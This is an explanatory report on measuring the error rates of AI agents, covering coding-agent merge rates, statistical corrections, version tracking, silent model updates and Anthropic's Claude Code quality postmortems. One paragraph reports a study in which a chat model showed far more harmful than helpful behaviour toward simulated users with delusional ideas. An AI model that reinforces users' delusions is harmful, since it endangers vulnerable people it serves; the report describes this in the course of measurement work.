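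The overall result comes mainly from OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 65% of the requests, had a high merge rate and included the co-author line in only 1.2% of its own requests. The results for individual agents don't show that human help raises acceptance either. More than half of Copilot's requests without the line were marked as unfinished drafts in their titles. When Yu and colleagues compared requests within the same repository (a project's code collection), the gap for another agent, Devin, fell from 33.5 points to 1.6. Among requests with more than one saved change, Copilot's gap fell to 4.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This comparison included only 38 Copilot requests without the line, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

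### Small slices and false alarms

Splitting decisions into more groups makes a hidden problem easier to find but also produces more false alarms. Five decision types, four agent versions and 24 hours of the day make 480 groups. If the retailer tests each group for a change at the 5% level, it can expect about 24 false alarms even if nothing has changed.

Each cell would average only about 21 decisions a day. At an error rate of 3.6%, nearly half of these cells would contain no errors, and a cell with two errors would have a measured rate of 9.5%. An audit sample of 600 decisions would provide barely one per cell.

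A merge rate based on few requests can be misleading, as documentation requests in AIDev show. In 2025, Li and colleagues called documentation a clear strength of coding agents, partly because developers merged 85.7% of such requests from Claude Code, compared with 76.5% of those from people. Claude Code's rate came from only 14 requests, of which developers merged 12, giving a 95% Wilson interval of 60% to 96%. In the larger dataset that Rahman and colleagues used, developers merged 75% of Claude Code's 32 documentation requests. That dataset also includes less popular projects, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

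The simplest remedy is to choose a few slices in advance. If the retailer checks its five decision types for the two versions it is comparing, it makes 10 tests and can expect one false alarm every two rounds. Analysts can still explore the other cells, but they should use new data to confirm any pattern they find.

If the retailer runs many tests, it can also require stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used it for 64 comparisons of merge rates between pairs of agents on the same task type. They also left out pairs in which either agent had fewer than 10 requests. Only six differences had p-values below the corrected threshold of about 0.00078, and five of those were in bug fixes. The correction makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses real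 differences, especially in small cells.

False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts with each cell's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. To keep false alarms to about 10% of all alarms, the retailer sorts its 480 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with:

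rank × 0.10 / 480

The limit is about 0.0002 for the smallest p-value and 0.0025 for the twelfth. If the twelfth p-value is 0.002 and every larger p-value is above its limit, the retailer investigates the first 12 cells and can expect about one of them to be a false alarm. Using the 5% level for every cell would instead produce about 24 false alarms in addition to the real ones.

Partial pooling improves the estimates themselves by moving small cells towards an average. A simple version adds k imaginary decisions to each cell, with the average error rate for that decision type:

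Pooled rate = (errors + k × average rate) / (decisions + k)

Refunds have an average error rate of 2%. With k at 100, the estimated error rate for a cell with 2 errors in 20 refunds falls from 10% to (2 + 2) / 120, or 3.3%. The estimate for a cell with 100 errors in 1,000 refunds falls only from 10% to 9.3%, because it is based on 50 times as many refunds.

The right k depends on how much the cells' true error rates vary. A value of 100 suits refunds if those rates have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and a smaller k is better if they vary more. The retailer should pool refunds only with other refunds, because pulling their estimates towards an average that includes damage claims would overstate their error rates. Pooling can also hide a high error rate in a small cell until more data arrive.

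### Coding agents compared by task

The 2026 release of AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). Most research uses its subset of 33,596 pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The pull requests date from December 2024 to the end of July 2025, so the data covers agents that are now more than a year old.

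The table shows the share of requests that developers merged, using data from Rahman and colleagues. The last column weights each task type by its number of requests.

| Coding agent | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 92% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Cursor | 74% | 60% | 68% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 75% | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Devin | 71% | 54% | 43% | 54% |
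| Copilot | 61% | 38% | 42% | 43% |

Rahman and colleagues report an average of 66% for Claude Code because they weight every task type equally. Claude Code's three requests for performance improvements therefore count as much as its 250 for new features.

The agents do different mixes of work, but this explains almost none of the 40-point gap in merge rate between Codex and Copilot. Bug fixes make up 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's, yet if Copilot had Codex's mix, its merge rate would still be about 43%. The agents also get their tasks in different ways. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) notes that maintainers assign Copilot reported issues, whereas Devin can explore a project's code and select tasks.

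The choice of requests makes a much bigger difference. Pinna and colleagues used only closed requests that came from projects with certain open licences and had received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed requests from Python projects up to November 2025.

| Coding agent | All 33,549 classified requests | 7,156 closed requests with outside feedback | 9,428 closed requests in Python projects |
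|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 78% | 90% |
| Cursor | 65% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| Devin | 54% | 62% | 38% |
| Copilot | 43% | 68% | 69% |

Codex has the highest rate in all three sets, but Copilot moves from last place to fourth and then third. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 10 among requests with outside feedback. This may be partly because that set leaves out Copilot's open drafts, which count as failures in the first column, and the many Codex requests that developers merged without comment.

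Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor because merge rates range from 55.4% for performance work to 84.0% for routine maintenance. But agents can differ even more within a single task type. In the same data, developers merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. The period covered also affects the rates. Devin's data start five months before Codex's, and when the researchers compared only the 11 weeks that all the agents shared, Devin's overall rate rose to 68.0%, the same as Copilot's.

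Approval rates may depend as much on the project that receives a request as on the agent that writes it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' requests to make software run faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent requests accepted 33% of the new ones, while projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%. One owner merged a Copilot fix after 18 minutes without commenting, and had already merged 7 of the project's 8 other closed agent requests. Another project had merged 2 of 14, and its Copilot request closed after seven days without comments.

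*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) used a multilevel model to estimate how much of this variation lies between repositories. The model pulls estimates for small repositories part of the way towards the average. Differences between repositories accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether requests were rejected, after the model adjusted for the agent, the task type and other features. When agents' and people's requests were compared across the same set of repositories, the differences between repositories were larger for agents' requests.

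A merge may involve very little checking. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open requests through the account of the developer who started them, so the same person may both start and accept the work. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the code was bad. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the most common pattern among rejected requests was little or no attention from reviewers before the request closed.

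The retailer could make the same mistake if one team of reviewers handled all the bank payments and another handled all the store credit. A difference in approval rates might then come from the teams rather than the agents. If each team sometimes reviews both types, the retailer can use its log to compare them within the same team.

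## Comparing agent versions

The retailer's log lists the agent that overpaid for the coffee machine as version 4.2. The version number is useful only if it changes with every update that can alter the agent's decisions. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions on Tuesday and the version number is still 4.2 on Wednesday, the error rate for version 4.2 combines the results of two different agents.

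### What belongs in a version

The model is only one part of an agent. The retailer's version 4.2 has seven components, and a change to any of them could change a refund.

| Component | Setting in version 4.2 | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot (a fixed copy of a model) | Supplier's release of 3 August | A new release misreads receipts |
| System prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Revision 61 | A request for short answers makes the agent skip its discount check |
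| Reasoning effort (how long the model thinks) | High | At medium, the agent misses details |
| Tools | Orders, receipts, payments | Without receipts, the agent relies on the list price |
| Retrieved data | Returns policy of 1 September | A longer return period makes more refunds correct |
| Permission rules | Refunds up to £100 without review | At £150, staff see fewer refunds |
| Surrounding software | Build 2210 | A bug cuts off the start of long chats |

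An agent's version should include retrieved data that applies to every customer, such as the returns policy, but not data that is an input to only one decision, such as a customer's own order. If the version included the order, every decision would have its own version.

Comparing agent versions requires the same details about subagents as about the main agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports complaints that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, more often than users expected. This was visible only in the detailed logs.

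The retailer can combine the seven settings into one identifier using a hash, the same kind of short code that is used to detect altered log records. Its software writes the settings to a file in a fixed order, computes the hash and adds the first few characters to the readable label, producing an identifier such as 4.2-a91f3c. It saves the file once and stores the identifier with every decision. Moving even a comma in the prompt changes the identifier. The software should read the settings in force when the agent decides rather than rely on release notes, which list only what engineers meant to release. The identifier fits in OpenTelemetry's field for an agent's version, which accepts any text (its examples are "1.0.0" and "2025-05-01").

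Frequent small changes leave few audited decisions for each identifier, so the retailer should also keep a separate hash for each component. Analysts can then combine versions that share a model and a prompt, if they have good reason to think the remaining differences don't matter.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

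| Change | In force | Claude models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those on the default setting |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after more than an hour |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those using the new prompt |

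Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. The company eventually reversed the change.

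The deletion bug came from an update meant to make old sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The update was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and it chose odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text from earlier requests.

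The brevity instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

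Together, the changes looked like broad but inconsistent degradation. On 1 April, a session might have had lower effort, missing reasoning, both or neither. On 12 April, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three problems, but Anthropic added the brevity instruction on 16 April. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

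An average also hides a fault that affects few cases. Suppose a similar bug at the retailer raises the error rate from 4% to 12% in resumed cases only. If a tenth of all cases are resumed, the overall rate rises from 4% to 4.8%. For someone who works mostly in resumed sessions, the rate would at least double. Simon Willison is one such user. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), he counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in recent ones.

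A complete version identifier would have separated the sessions run at lower effort or with the brevity instruction from the rest. To isolate the deletion bug, analysts would also have had to compare resumed sessions with new ones, because both ran on the same build.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the problems

Anthropic's tests did show slightly worse results for the effort setting, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind. InfoQ's conclusion that Anthropic's evaluations and internal use caught none of the three problems is therefore too strong for that setting.

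The deletion bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Many staff were also using builds meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display of Claude's thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested an external build. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

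The tests of the brevity instruction covered too little, and small drops are hard to detect anyway. If a change lowered an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%, an evaluation that gave each version a different set of 500 tasks would detect the drop only about one time in five. Giving both versions the same tasks would make the drop easier to detect.

In response, Anthropic will have more staff use the exact public build. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines. New tools make prompt changes easier to review, and instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable will also have a soak period, in which Anthropic watches them before going further, and a gradual release.

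Code review may also improve. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and all the relevant code repositories, it found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. Because Anthropic already knew about the bug, this test gives little information about how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

Outsiders had also looked for the cause, including one user who audited thousands of Claude Code session files. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted Anthropic to announce changes to the system prompt. Companies that build on Claude Code could then at least mark the start of a new version in their own logs on the right date.

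### Changes on the supplier's side

A company that builds its own agents usually rents the model from a supplier, which may change the model without changing its name. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever snapshot the supplier currently chooses. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented how to select a fixed snapshot, and only two listed the snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Between May 2024 and late 2025, DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases. OpenAI likewise warns in an API changelog entry that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated".

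A model name without a date may be an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's documentation, a name such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" has referred to one fixed snapshot since the Claude 4.6 generation, while the short names of some older models point to the latest dated snapshot. The retailer should check what the supplier means by the name and choose a fixed snapshot where it can.

Even a fixed snapshot may behave differently on different servers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared nine ways of running the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One difference was batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Changing only that changed the model's top choice of next token (a word or part of one) on 1.0% of prompts. Two tokens were almost tied on most of these prompts, so overall averages looked normal. The retailer's agent might likewise change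 its decisions mostly on borderline claims.

The version identifier should include the name of the host as well as the model, because the host can also affect how an agent performs. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, and that most hosts don't disclose the numerical precision at which they run a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers served a different model from the one they advertised.

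*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behavior drifted even though Anthropic documents the model's name as referring to a fixed version. One component of the bias it measured halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The cause may be a change in the serving software, which customers don't control, rather than in the weights. The paper recommends recording the model's name, the date of each test and the model's answers to some standard questions.

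Two studies give a rough idea of how often such changes happen. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which hosts serve models. They recorded the probabilities the models gave to possible first tokens and looked for lasting shifts. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No supplier confirmed a change. Two of those contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

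*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the models' answers. The researchers looked for short prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens were so nearly tied that its answer varied between attempts. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it keeps giving the same answer. In 23 days of daily checks, 8 of 53 endpoints showed lasting changes. That is about one change per endpoint every five months, although the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints, which may change more often. One host, Together AI, confirmed one of the eight changes in its changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

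A shift in token probabilities doesn't necessarily make decisions worse, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured a change in behaviour that would matter to users. They tested how "gpt-5-chat-latest" responded to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, on the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio was roughly reversed. The sample is small. The word "latest" in the name suggests that OpenAI could update the model, but a company that logged only that name would have recorded a single version.

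The retailer can guard against this by running a fixed set of test cases every night. Hourly checks with the method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues would have cost an average of about $0.52 a year per endpoint. Some suppliers also return a code for their own configuration, such as the "system_fingerprint" field in Microsoft's API, which customers can use to monitor changes made under the same model name. When the code or the test results change, the retailer should start a new version in its log, even if it has changed nothing itself.

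### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The debate over suppliers changing their models began with GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June 2023 snapshots. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1% on 1,000 questions, half of them about primes. The first version of the study used only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that version's drop from 97.6% to 2.4%.

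*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply from AI as Normal Technology, argued that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The reply reported a test of the snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite", so a test with only primes made the March snapshot look very accurate and the June snapshot very inaccurate. The study's coding measure had a similar flaw, because it counted code as a failure if the model surrounded it with extra text.

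The critics' composites were unusually hard, however, because the critics had left out numbers with small factors. Chen and colleagues later drew composites at random, so many were even, and March GPT-4 recognised most of them. It also wrote out its reasoning when asked, which raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June snapshot did not write out its reasoning when asked, and its answers averaged four characters. It may still have had the ability, but it no longer used it in response to that prompt.

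For the retailer, a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of ability. If a new snapshot writes "£150, after the discount" where the payment software expects only a number, the refund fails. A new prompt may fix this, so it makes sense to adjust the prompt before rejecting a new model. The test set also needs both claims the agent should accept and claims it should refuse, because an agent that accepts every claim would score 100% on a set of genuine ones.

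Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly dated, so their results aren't evidence of hidden changes under a fixed name.

### Replaying old cases and running in the shadow

A replay gives the new version cases that the old version has already handled. The retailer restores the order, photograph and policy as they were at the time and blocks any real payment. Because both versions handle the same cases, auditors can focus on the ones with different outcomes.

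Suppose engineers replay 2,000 refunds through both versions and the outcomes differ in 50. Auditors find that only the new version is wrong in 30 of these, only the old version in 14, and both in 6. The new version's error rate is therefore 0.8 percentage points higher (30 minus 14, divided by 2,000). If the versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The auditors needed to check only the 50 differing cases to measure this gap, but they would have to sample the other 1,950 to estimate either version's error rate.

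Some differences come from randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The retailer should therefore also run the old version twice and compare the results. If two runs of version 4.2 differ in 30 of the 2,000 refunds, 50 differences between versions may be mostly random.

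Replays work less well when the new version does something the old one didn't. If it asks the customer for a second photograph, the log contains no reply. Engineers can have another model play the customer, but real customers may answer differently. Old cases also leave out new products and new kinds of fraud. A team that keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent passes the same 2,000 cases may only be fitting the prompt to those cases, so some cases should stay unused until the final check.

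In shadow running, both versions receive live cases, but only the old one acts. The software logs the payments and messages the new version proposes without sending them. This tests the new version on current cases without any risk to customers, but nearly doubles the cost of running the model. It suits simple refunds better than long damage claims, in which the customer keeps replying to the old version. Once the new version would have asked a different question, the rest of the conversation no longer shows how it would have performed.

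### Releasing to a few customers first

A small release lets the new version act on perhaps 5% of cases while the old version handles the rest, so a fault in the new version would affect about 500 of the retailer's 10,000 daily decisions. The retailer can then raise the share to 25%, 50% and finally 100%.

Software should choose the 5% at random. Staff who volunteer to try a new version tend to use it differently from customers, as Anthropic's experience with its internal builds suggests. Each stage has to last long enough for slow faults to appear. If a release had moved from 5% to 100% within an hour, the Claude Code deletion bug would not have appeared before the full release, because no session could yet have been idle for an hour.

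The first stage is mainly useful for finding frequent or severe faults. Refunds make up about 400 of the 500 daily decisions. Even if auditors check all 400 and find no severe errors, the true severe-error rate could be about 0.75%.

### Random assignment

The simplest but weakest way to compare versions is to move everyone to the new one and compare the error rate before and after. Suppose the retailer switches versions on 27 December and the error rate rises from 3.6% to 4.4% the next week. The new version may be worse, or customers may be returning gifts without order numbers. Standardising for mix shift corrects for a larger share of damage claims but not for refunds becoming harder, so the old version might have had an even higher error rate that week, such as 5%.

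Running both versions at the same time and randomly assigning each case to one of them avoids this, because holidays, courier faults and new reviewers then affect both about equally. Reviewers and auditors should not see which version made a proposal. People should audit decisions from both versions, because a judge model may be more lenient towards one than the other.

Each case should stay with the version that started it. If the old version tells a customer that a photograph will be enough to settle her claim, and the new version then refuses the claim because she has no receipt, neither version is clearly responsible for the result. Customers might also reopen a refused claim in the hope of getting a more generous version. The software can prevent both problems by computing a number from 0 to 99 from the customer's account identifier and sending accounts below 50 to one version and the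 rest to the other, so that each customer always gets the same version.

Analysts should count each case under the version it was assigned to, even if the agent hands the case to staff. They should also check that the cases were split as intended. If 8,000 cases were meant to be split equally but divide into 4,150 and 3,850, the assignment or the logging is probably faulty, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 such splits.

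Releasing two changes together makes it hard to measure the effect of either. Anthropic introduced the brevity instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a drop in quality among users who switched that day could have come from the model or the prompt. The retailer could instead test all four combinations of the old and new models and prompts. Half of all cases would use each prompt, so the retailer could measure both changes with the same cases. The test could also show whether a prompt works well with one model but badly with the other, though that would take a much larger sample.

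### How many decisions to check

Suppose version 4.2 gets 2% of refunds wrong and the retailer wants to know whether version 5 gets 3% wrong. The number of checked decisions per version, n, depends on the two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 checked decisions per version.

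| Error rates | Checked decisions per version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |

Detecting a difference of half a percentage point instead of one requires more than three times as many cases. The retailer's fleet makes 8,000 refund decisions a day, which is enough for the 2% and 3% comparison. But if auditors check 300 refunds a day, half from each version, they will need about 25 days to check enough of them.

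### Showing that a new version is no worse

Often a new version is cheaper or faster, and the retailer only needs to know that it isn't much worse. Failing to find a difference in an ordinary test doesn't establish this. If auditors find 6 errors in 300 refunds from each version, both observed error rates are 2%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to +2.2 points, so version 5 could still have twice the error rate of version 4.2.

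A non-inferiority test starts with a margin, the largest increase in error rate that the retailer would accept. The new version passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and auditors check 3,100 refunds per version. They find 62 errors from version 4.2 (2.0%) and 68 from version 5 (2.2%). The interval for the increase runs from about −0.5 to +0.9 points, so version 5 passes. It may be slightly better or worse than version 4.2, but its error rate is unlikely to be a full point higher.

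The retailer should set the margin before it sees the results, based on what the extra errors would cost. On 8,000 refunds a day, a one-point rise in the error rate means 80 more wrong refunds. If each costs £20, the new version has to save more than £1,600 a day to be worth using. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it accepted slightly worse results in exchange for shorter waits.

Small increases in the error rate can also add up. If five releases in a row each raise it by 0.8 percentage points, each might pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they raise the rate by four points. An occasional comparison with a much older version, or a fixed limit on the error rate, would reveal this.

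### Stopping a test early

As in an audit, checking the results every day and stopping once the difference becomes significant makes a false positive more likely. If two versions are equally good and the retailer tests them after each of 20 equal batches, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, it will declare a difference about 25% of the time, instead of 5% with a single test.

Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. After 500 checked refunds per version, the observed gap has to be about 1.9 points to pass the 5% test. If the true gap is one point, a team that stops the test when it passes there will report a gap nearly twice as large as the true one.

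The retailer can check the results early if it plans the checks in advance. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. To check after every case, the retailer needs the confidence sequences that Ameur and colleagues tested.

None of this applies to severe faults. If version 5 sends one customer's bank details to another, the retailer should stop the release at once, under rollback rules it wrote before the test began.

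## Comparing times of day

The retailer's error rate is 2.8% at 10am and 5.2% at 8pm. Many customers open their parcels after work and send damage claims then, so the rate could rise in the evening even if the supplier runs the same model all day. If the agents always get 2% of refunds and 10% of claims wrong, and claims make up 10% of decisions in the morning and 40% in the evening, the change in mix explains the whole difference.

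### Why rates vary by hour

Comparing times of day separately for each decision type removes the effect of changes in the mix of decisions. Any remaining variation could come from the model, the systems it uses or the people who review its work.

| Cause | Sign in the retailer's data |
|---|---|
| Different cases arrive | The overall error rate changes, but the rate for each type stays about the same |
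| The model or its servers behave differently | The same test case gets worse answers at some hours |
| Connected systems are slow or out of date | Tool calls fail, or return old or missing data |
| Reviewers tire or change shift | The approval rate changes, but the audited error rate doesn't |

Demand for AI models varies strongly by time of day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted models were lowest around 6–8am and highest around 3–4pm. From 9pm to 11pm the number of users rose again without a matching rise in requests, which suggests more of them were typing their own prompts and fewer were running automated jobs. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports similar cycles, with traffic highest on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC.

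Heavy demand can slow a model's answers. Less obviously, it can also change them slightly, because servers then process more requests in each batch. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same GPT-4.1 agent over five days, including a weekend. The agent finished faster at the weekend, but the average quality of its work was about the same.

The systems an agent connects to run on their own schedules. Suppose the courier uploads each day's delivery records at 2am. If a customer files a claim at 8pm for a parcel that arrived at 6pm, the delivery record won't be available yet, and the agent may wrongly refuse the claim. Lookups may also time out during the upload.

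Using the date from the wrong time zone can also cause errors at particular hours. At 00:30 on 1 September in London, it is 23:30 on 31 August in UTC. If a customer's return period ended on 31 August and they request a refund at that time, an agent that uses the UTC date will pay it even though the deadline has passed. This mistake can happen only between midnight and 1am during British Summer Time.

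Auditors, like reviewers, get tired. If they always check the morning's decisions first, their fatigue may look like a change in the agents, so the audit software should shuffle the cases.

### One physics question over three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether a model's accuracy depends on the time of day. They gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same question ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, had four statements about batteries and bulbs, and only the last was true. An answer earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly.

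The 6,930 answers scored an average of 0.63 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each set of ten and used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular rhythms of different lengths. They found six statistically significant rhythms, with periods ranging from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together these accounted for 20% of the variance in the averages. The gap between the highest and lowest points of the combined rhythm was 0.14.

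These figures look large, but averages of ten answers vary a lot by chance. The individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so with no daily or weekly pattern the variance of the averages would be:

0.26² / 10 = 0.0068

The published strengths of the six rhythms add up to 0.0014. If that is 20% of the variance, the total variance is about 0.0069, almost exactly what chance alone would produce. A small real rhythm could still be present, but chance can account for most of the variation.

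The significance test was also lenient because it checked about 88 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. Random data would produce about four significant rhythms on average, and six or more about a quarter of the time. Each of the six rhythms found accounts for about 3.4% of the variance, so four chance rhythms of that size would together account for about 14%.

The pattern doesn't fit the proposed cause very well either. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that suppliers may use cheaper methods when their servers are busy, which would produce a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. They found no 24-hour rhythm. They argue that the weekly cycle splits the daily one into rhythms of 21 and 28 hours, but the rhythms they found were 21.0 and 30.9 hours. They also link a 9.6-hour rhythm to a split 12-hour cycle, which they say should appear near 10.6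 and 9.2 hours, but their own formula gives 12.9 and 11.2.

Other data show little sign of a daily pattern. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, analysed about 50,000 answers from seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems, collected between March and May 2026. They compared each question only with itself at other times, so differences in question difficulty between hours could not create a false pattern. The hour of the day explained at most 0.11% of the variance in whether answers were correct, and the day of the week at most 0.04%. For a system that gets 85% of answers right, 0.11% means that accuracy at a given hour typically differs from the average by about 1.2 percentage points, and some of that is chance.

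The 20% and the 0.11% aren't directly comparable, because the 20% describes averages of ten answers and the 0.11% describes single answers. For single answers, the six GPT-4o rhythms account for about 2% of the variance. That is still much more than 0.11%, but it comes from one model and one question. Wang and colleagues, who found the 0.11%, usually collected each system's answers to a benchmark within a few days, so they could easily have missed a fault that lasted an afternoon.

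Chauvin and colleagues included the same GPT-4o snapshot in their hourly checks from June to December 2025 and detected no change. However, their method compares one 24-hour period with the next, so it would miss a pattern that repeats every day.

### Daily scores in GardenBench

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 100 everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a word or finding a route on a transit map. They ran most models every day at 2am Eastern time and more expensive ones less often. Between 17 and 31 August 2026, every model's score varied from day to day and some models swapped places in the ranking, but no model's score rose or fell steadily.

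Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day and that models may improve or degrade after release. But each model attempted each task only once per day. If a model gets 70% of 100 tasks right, its daily score has a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points from chance. The figure is probably lower, because a model gets some tasks right every time and others wrong every time. Over the two weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%, so chance would often reverse their order on a given day.

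Chance may also explain why some models varied more than others. The two DeepSeek models varied most, but they took only the roughly 35 text tasks because they can't process images. With that few tasks, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points.

In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between 26 and 27 July, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the two are connected. However, the score on 26 July was the model's highest so far, and an unusually high score tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed.

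As with replays, running every test twice in a row would show how much of this variation is noise. GardenBench can't detect hourly variation because it always runs at the same hour. This makes its results easier to compare across days, since any daily pattern affects them all equally.

### Three bugs in August 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

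| Bug | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic began to release a fix on 4 September |
| Servers produced odd characters | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| Servers sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus on 12 September |

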